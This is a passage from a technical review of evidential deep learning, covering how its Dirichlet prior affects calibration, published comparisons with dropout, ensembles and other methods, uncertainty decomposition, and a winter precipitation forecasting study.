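EDL adds one unit to every class, which pulls the mean towards equal probabilities. The pull is stronger with more classes. Suppose a network outputs 50 units of evidence for one class and none for the others. With 100 classes, the parameter for that class is 51 and S is 150, so its probability is 51/150 = 0.34. If such predictions are nearly always correct, the network is severely under-confident.

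| Classes | Probability from 50 units of evidence | Evidence needed for a probability of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 8 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 80 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 890 |

Training can compensate by producing more evidence, but the KL penalty on evidence for the wrong classes can interfere. This interference probably contributed to the 26.4% calibration error that Pandey, Choi and Yu measured on CIFAR-100 with the penalty at full strength.

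Grefsrud and colleagues explain why some bias of this kind is hard to avoid. If a coin has landed heads s times in N tosses and the prior adds a imaginary heads and a imaginary tails, the estimated probability of heads is

(s + a) / (N + 2a)

After one toss that lands heads, the estimated probability of heads is 2/3 if a = 1. As a approaches zero, the estimate approaches 1 and its variance approaches zero, so one toss produces complete certainty. Only a = 0 gives an unbiased estimate, one that is correct on average whatever the coin's probability of heads. A prior that prevents over-confidence on little data therefore introduces bias, although the bias fades as data accumulate.

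A biased estimate can still have a calibrated mean if the prior describes the population correctly. If the coins' probabilities of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then of the coins that land heads on the first toss, two thirds on average will land heads on the second. But EDL's prior for 100 classes, a flat Dirichlet, describes most image data badly. Under this prior, the most likely class has an average probability of only about 0.05, whereas most photographs in a standard data set have one clear label.

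In ordinary classifiers, temperature scaling reduces miscalibration with little computation. It divides all the logits of a trained network by one number, chosen so that the probabilities fit held-out data as well as possible. Tuning EDL's prior weight has a similar effect because it is equivalent to dividing the evidence by a constant. If the prior adds 0.1 to each class instead of 1, the 50 units of evidence in the 100-class example give a probability of 50.1/60 = 0.835. Chen, Gao and Xu tuned the prior weight for accuracy, but it could be tuned for calibration in the same way.

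### Measured calibration of the mean

Real data sets contain labels, not true probabilities, so a measured calibration error depends on the choice of bins. Grefsrud and colleagues avoided this problem by generating data with known class probabilities. Each input was a point in a plane, and its class probabilities depended only on its distance from the centre. The two classes overlapped so much that even someone who knew the true probabilities would classify only about 74% of the points correctly. They compared EDL with Monte Carlo dropout, two kinds of neural ensemble, and two Bayesian methods that do not use neural networks, using training sets of 250 to 10,000 points.

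All six methods had reasonably well-calibrated means where training points were common, and their estimates moved closer to the true probabilities as the training set grew. When the neural methods gave a class a probability close to 1, they were over-confident on one data set but not on the other. EDL did well here, but the conditions favoured it, because the prior is weak with two classes and the KL penalty was at most a few hundredths of its 2018 strength.

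Carlotti and colleagues tested more methods on real data using the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the one-hot label, summed over the classes and averaged over the test inputs. It equals the error term in EDL's squared-error loss, measured on new data. A perfect score is 0, and assigning equal probability to ten classes gives 0.9. The score also depends on accuracy, so it is most informative about calibration when the networks are about equally accurate.

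For unfamiliar images, they replaced the label with a uniform distribution, so a low score means that the prediction gave every class nearly the same probability. The table gives their average scores over four runs for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Brier score, CIFAR-10 | Score against uniform, CIFAR-100 | Score against uniform, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 75.4 | 0.352 | 0.096 | 0.049 |
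| Re-EDL | 89.4 | 0.174 | 0.661 | 0.630 |
| Posterior Network | 81.7 | 0.262 | 0.461 | 0.473 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 95.3 | 0.073 | 0.596 | 0.611 |
| Deep ensemble | 96.1 | 0.059 | 0.522 | 0.420 |
| Density-informed pseudo-counts | 95.0 | 0.098 | 0.325 | 0.111 |

The ensemble and dropout had the best Brier scores on familiar images. Dropout was only 0.3 points more accurate than the density-informed method, so most of the gap between their Brier scores must come from their predicted probabilities.

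EDL's seemingly excellent scores on unfamiliar images don't show that it distinguished them from familiar ones. Its uncertainty separated them from the familiar CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of only about 75%, so its uncertainty was also high on many familiar images. Its accuracy varied by about 15 points between runs, which suggests that some runs had trained badly.

Leaving out one factor of the density-informed evidence at a time shows what each does to calibration (n is the number of training examples):

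| Evidence for each class | Accuracy (%) | Brier score, CIFAR-10 | Score against uniform, SVHN | AUROC, SVHN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n × density × probability | 95.0 | 0.098 | 0.103 | 96.9 |
| n × probability | 95.0 | 0.083 | 0.641 | 50.1 |
| density × probability | 95.0 | 0.765 | 0.000 | 96.9 |

In the second row, the evidence is so large that the prior hardly matters, and the means are almost exactly the classifier's own probabilities. These probabilities have a better Brier score on familiar images than the full method's. The density therefore makes predictions slightly underconfident on CIFAR-10, in return for far less confidence on house numbers.

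The last row has the same accuracy and AUROC as the first, but its probabilities are much worse. A ten-class network that always gave the correct class about 17% and divided the rest equally would get the same Brier score, 0.765. Most papers on Dirichlet networks report accuracy and out-of-distribution detection, which would not reveal this failure.

The spectra from the LAMOST telescope were harder. With two classes, galaxies and quasars, always predicting 50% for each would give a Brier score of 0.5. EDL averaged 0.759 and dropout 0.606, both worse than that baseline. The ensemble scored 0.150 and the density-informed method 0.156. Carlotti and colleagues attribute the failures to the severe imbalance between the two classes. Neither their study nor the one by Grefsrud and colleagues includes a temperature-scaled network, so it remains unclear whether a Dirichlet output improves on that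 simple correction.

Language models are usually criticized for over-confidence. In *Calibrating LLMs with Information-Theoretic Evidential Deep Learning* (2025), Yawei Li and colleagues apply EDL to large language models fine-tuned on small data sets. They argue that EDL's loss can make the Dirichlet too concentrated. They add an information bottleneck to limit how much information about the input can influence the evidence, and they report better results than earlier EDL methods and non-evidential methods. Over-confidence here is compatible with under-confidence on CIFAR-100, because a multiple-choice question with four options has a much weaker flat prior than a 100-class problem. With four options, 50 units of evidence for one option give it a probability of 0.94.

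### Whether uncertain predictions are wrong more often

For selective classification, Shen and colleagues scored each familiar test image by its total uncertainty, because mistakes can come from ambiguous images as well as from a lack of knowledge. The nine methods differed by only four points of AUROC at finding mistakes on CIFAR-10, though Shen and colleagues report a clear advantage for the networks distilled from several classifiers.

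The small differences are not surprising, because the largest mean probability ignores the strength S and an ordinary classifier provides the same score. The networks that Shen and colleagues trained with a plain squared error instead of the Dirichlet losses were also about as good at identifying ambiguous images.

The uncertainty mass u does depend on S. In *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023) examined whether u is higher where a network makes more mistakes. They trained 90 LeNet networks on MNIST with different random seeds, using the log loss and the usual KL penalty. For each digit, they compared the average uncertainty with the recall, the share of that digit's images the network classified correctly. They repeated the experiment with Prior Networks and with EDL-GEN, the version of EDL that generates its own outliers.

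| Method | Pearson correlation | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| EDL | −0.998 | −0.852 |
| EDL-GEN | −0.490 | −0.432 |
| Prior Networks | −0.403 | −0.432 |

In EDL, uncertainty rose almost linearly as a digit's recall fell. The Pearson correlation measures how well a straight line fits the points, while the Spearman correlation uses only their order. The gap between EDL's Pearson and Spearman correlations suggests that a few digits with very low recall largely determine the straight-line fit, and that the relationship is weaker among the rest.

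This correlation is useful to someone who wants to know which classes the network confuses. But it counts against interpreting u as missing evidence, because MNIST contains about the same number of examples of every digit. Davies and colleagues conclude that EDL mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

They also found that they could predict an input's class from u alone. They fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on four sets of texts, and trained LeNet on MNIST as before. They then trained three simple classifiers to predict the class of each test input from its uncertainty value, using 80% of the test set for training and the rest for testing. The table gives the results of the best classifier, averaged over 50 runs.

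| Data set | Classes | Accuracy from uncertainty alone (%) | Accuracy of the full network (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 2 | 94.3 | 94.0 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 2 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| Blog (author's gender) | 2 | 77.5 | 77.0 |
| Newsgroups (topics) | 20 | 76.2 | 80.1 |
| MNIST (digits) | 10 | 37.9 | 98.1 |

On the film reviews, the network gave nearly the same uncertainty, u, to every review it predicted to be positive, and a different value to every review it predicted to be negative. A threshold between the two values separates the positive predictions from the negative ones, so u is almost useless for finding mistakes. If all the positive predictions have u = 0.05 and all the negative ones have u = 0.08, abstaining on the most uncertain reviews means rejecting the negative predictions first, whether they are right or wrong. When both kinds of prediction have the same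 error rate, this does not lower the error rate among the remaining reviews.

Davies and colleagues hypothesise that the KL penalty is the cause. Where classes overlap in the training data, the penalty reduces the evidence for all of them, so classes that overlap more get higher uncertainty. This agrees with the optimum of the 2018 loss, which has a high uncertainty u for thoroughly ambiguous inputs.

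The networks trained on outliers hardly showed the effect. On MNIST, EDL-GEN's uncertainty predicted the digit with 14.7% accuracy and that of Prior Networks with 15.2%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. On the film reviews, Prior Networks reached 55%, against 50% for guessing. But these comparisons do not isolate the penalty, and it cannot account for the effect alone, because EDL-GEN also penalises evidence for the wrong classes with a KL term. Training EDL with and without the penalty, and changing nothing else, would test the penalty's role more directly.

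### Testing the spread with several labels per input

As with the two bags of coins, one label per blurred photograph cannot expose the wrong spread, but two labels from different people can.

| Distribution of the probability of "cat" | One label is "cat" | Both labels are "cat" | The two labels agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: half 0.9, half 0.3 | 60% | 45.0% | 70.0% |
| Dir(60, 40) | 60% | 36.2% | 52.5% |
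| Dir(1, 0.67) | 60% | 45.0% | 70.0% |

People agree more often than Dir(60, 40) predicts, because most photographs are clearer than the network's output suggests. Two labels per photograph are enough to test only the mean and variance, so Dir(1, 0.67) passes even though it is a continuous distribution and the true probability takes only two values. With three labels per photograph, the true values make all three "cat" 37.8% of the time, while Dir(1, 0.67) predicts 36.8%. Detecting that difference would take many thousands of photographs.

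*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Gustaf Ahdritz and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general definition. A predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same predicted second-order distribution, the true class probabilities follow that distribution. With k independent labels per input, one can check a weaker version, which requires the predicted frequencies of every combination of k labels to match the observed ones. This version approaches the full definition as k increases.

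Higher-order calibration guarantees that the predicted aleatoric uncertainty equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of the inputs in the group. For the photographs, the average entropy of the true probabilities is 0.468. Dir(60, 40) has an expected entropy of 0.668, which overstates the aleatoric uncertainty. Dir(1, 0.67) gives 0.455, which is close but not exact because only its mean and variance are correct.

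Researchers can also use inputs with several labels to repair a predictor, by fitting a new distribution to the labels in each group. Ahdritz and colleagues applied their method to image classification and report that it meaningfully separated the two kinds of uncertainty. Suitable data are scarce, but CIFAR-10H, for example, has about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. With 50 labels, the observed share of "cat" labels for a photograph typically differs from the true probability by less than 0.07, which is precise enough to distinguish 0.3 from 0.9. However, human disagreement is the right standard only if the network's task is to predict what people would say.

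The losses covered by Shen and colleagues' theorem fix the best strength in advance, so it matches the true spread only by luck.

Calibration can also be tested on synthetic data, where the true probabilities are known. In the experiment by Grefsrud and colleagues, EDL's estimates moved closer to the true probabilities as the training set grew, but the average standard deviation of its outputs rose. For the other five methods, the average standard deviation fell or stayed constant on the familiar test data.

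Grefsrud and colleagues do not explain this increase, and they caution against generalising beyond their three simple data sets. One possible explanation is that a network can fit a few hundred noisy labels almost individually and output strong, one-sided evidence for each. It could not do this with thousands of overlapping points, so its evidence would be weaker.

### Forecasting snow and rain

Weather forecasters have long treated calibration as a practical requirement. In *Evidential Deep Learning*, Schreck, Gagne and colleagues (2023) trained a network to predict whether winter precipitation would fall as rain, snow, sleet or freezing rain. The inputs were profiles of temperature, dewpoint and wind from the ground up to 5 km, taken from a weather model with a 13-km grid. The labels were reports the public submitted from 2015 to mid-2022. The network was tested on reports from after 1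 July 2020, which were later than any it had trained on.

The evidential network, which followed the 2018 method, had similar reliability to an ordinary softmax network. Its Brier skill score, which compares a forecast with long-term weather frequencies, was better than the softmax network's for rain and snow and slightly worse for sleet and freezing rain. Both networks were over-confident when they gave sleet a high probability. Schreck and colleagues suggest that some people may have reported wet snow as sleet. With only four classes, the prior did not cause the severe under-confidence that it can cause with 100 classes.

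They tested the ranking by discarding the most uncertain forecasts and recalculating the Brier score on the rest. For rain and snow, the score improved steadily as they discarded more. The improvement was greatest for snow and smallest for freezing rain. An ensemble of 100 Monte Carlo dropout passes produced very similar curves, so the evidential network provided about the same ranking in a single pass.

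The study gives weaker support to the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Schreck and colleagues found that the aleatoric part was consistently larger, and took this as a sign that variability in the data outweighed the model's uncertainty. The formulas guarantee this result for the evidential network. The epistemic share of each class's variance is 1 / (S + 1), and S is at least 4 with four classes, so the epistemic part cannot exceed a fifth of the total, even when the network has no evidence. The dropout ensemble has no such limit, so its similar result better supports their interpretation.

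They also mapped the uncertainty for a severe winter storm on 17 December 2016. The value of u was highest along the line where rain turned to freezing rain, and reached 1 in a small area between northern Georgia and southern Kentucky. One explanation they offer is that people find it hard to tell rain from freezing rain. If so, more reports of the same kind would not remove the uncertainty, and u again partly measures aleatoric uncertainty.

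### Calibration when the data change

The weather network stayed reliable on reports from later years, but the seasons and instruments of those years probably resembled the ones it had trained on. Grefsrud and colleagues tested larger changes by moving away from the centre of their synthetic data. At the outer edge of the training distribution, where data were sparse, the neural methods were no longer calibrated on one data set but matched the true probabilities almost perfectly on the other, because their extrapolations happened to be correct. Such failures barely affect an average over the whole test set, since few test points lie near the edge.

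Much further out, most of the neural methods gave one class a probability of about 1. EDL's estimates were scattered around 0.9 on one data set, but its standard deviation was close to zero in most of these tests. The Gaussian process, one of the two Bayesian methods without a neural network, returned to a probability of about 0.5 with high uncertainty.

In a further experiment, both classes had the same distribution, so the correct probability was 0.5 everywhere. With a weak enough penalty, EDL was the only neural method that still predicted 0.5 far from the data. But its standard deviation there was again close to zero, despite the lack of nearby training examples.

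Grefsrud and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the ReLU activation function, which makes a network's logits change linearly once an input is far enough from the data. They repeated the tests with tanh, whose output is bounded. EDL's uncertainty then sometimes rose far from the data, but it varied widely with direction, even though the true probabilities depended only on distance from the centre.
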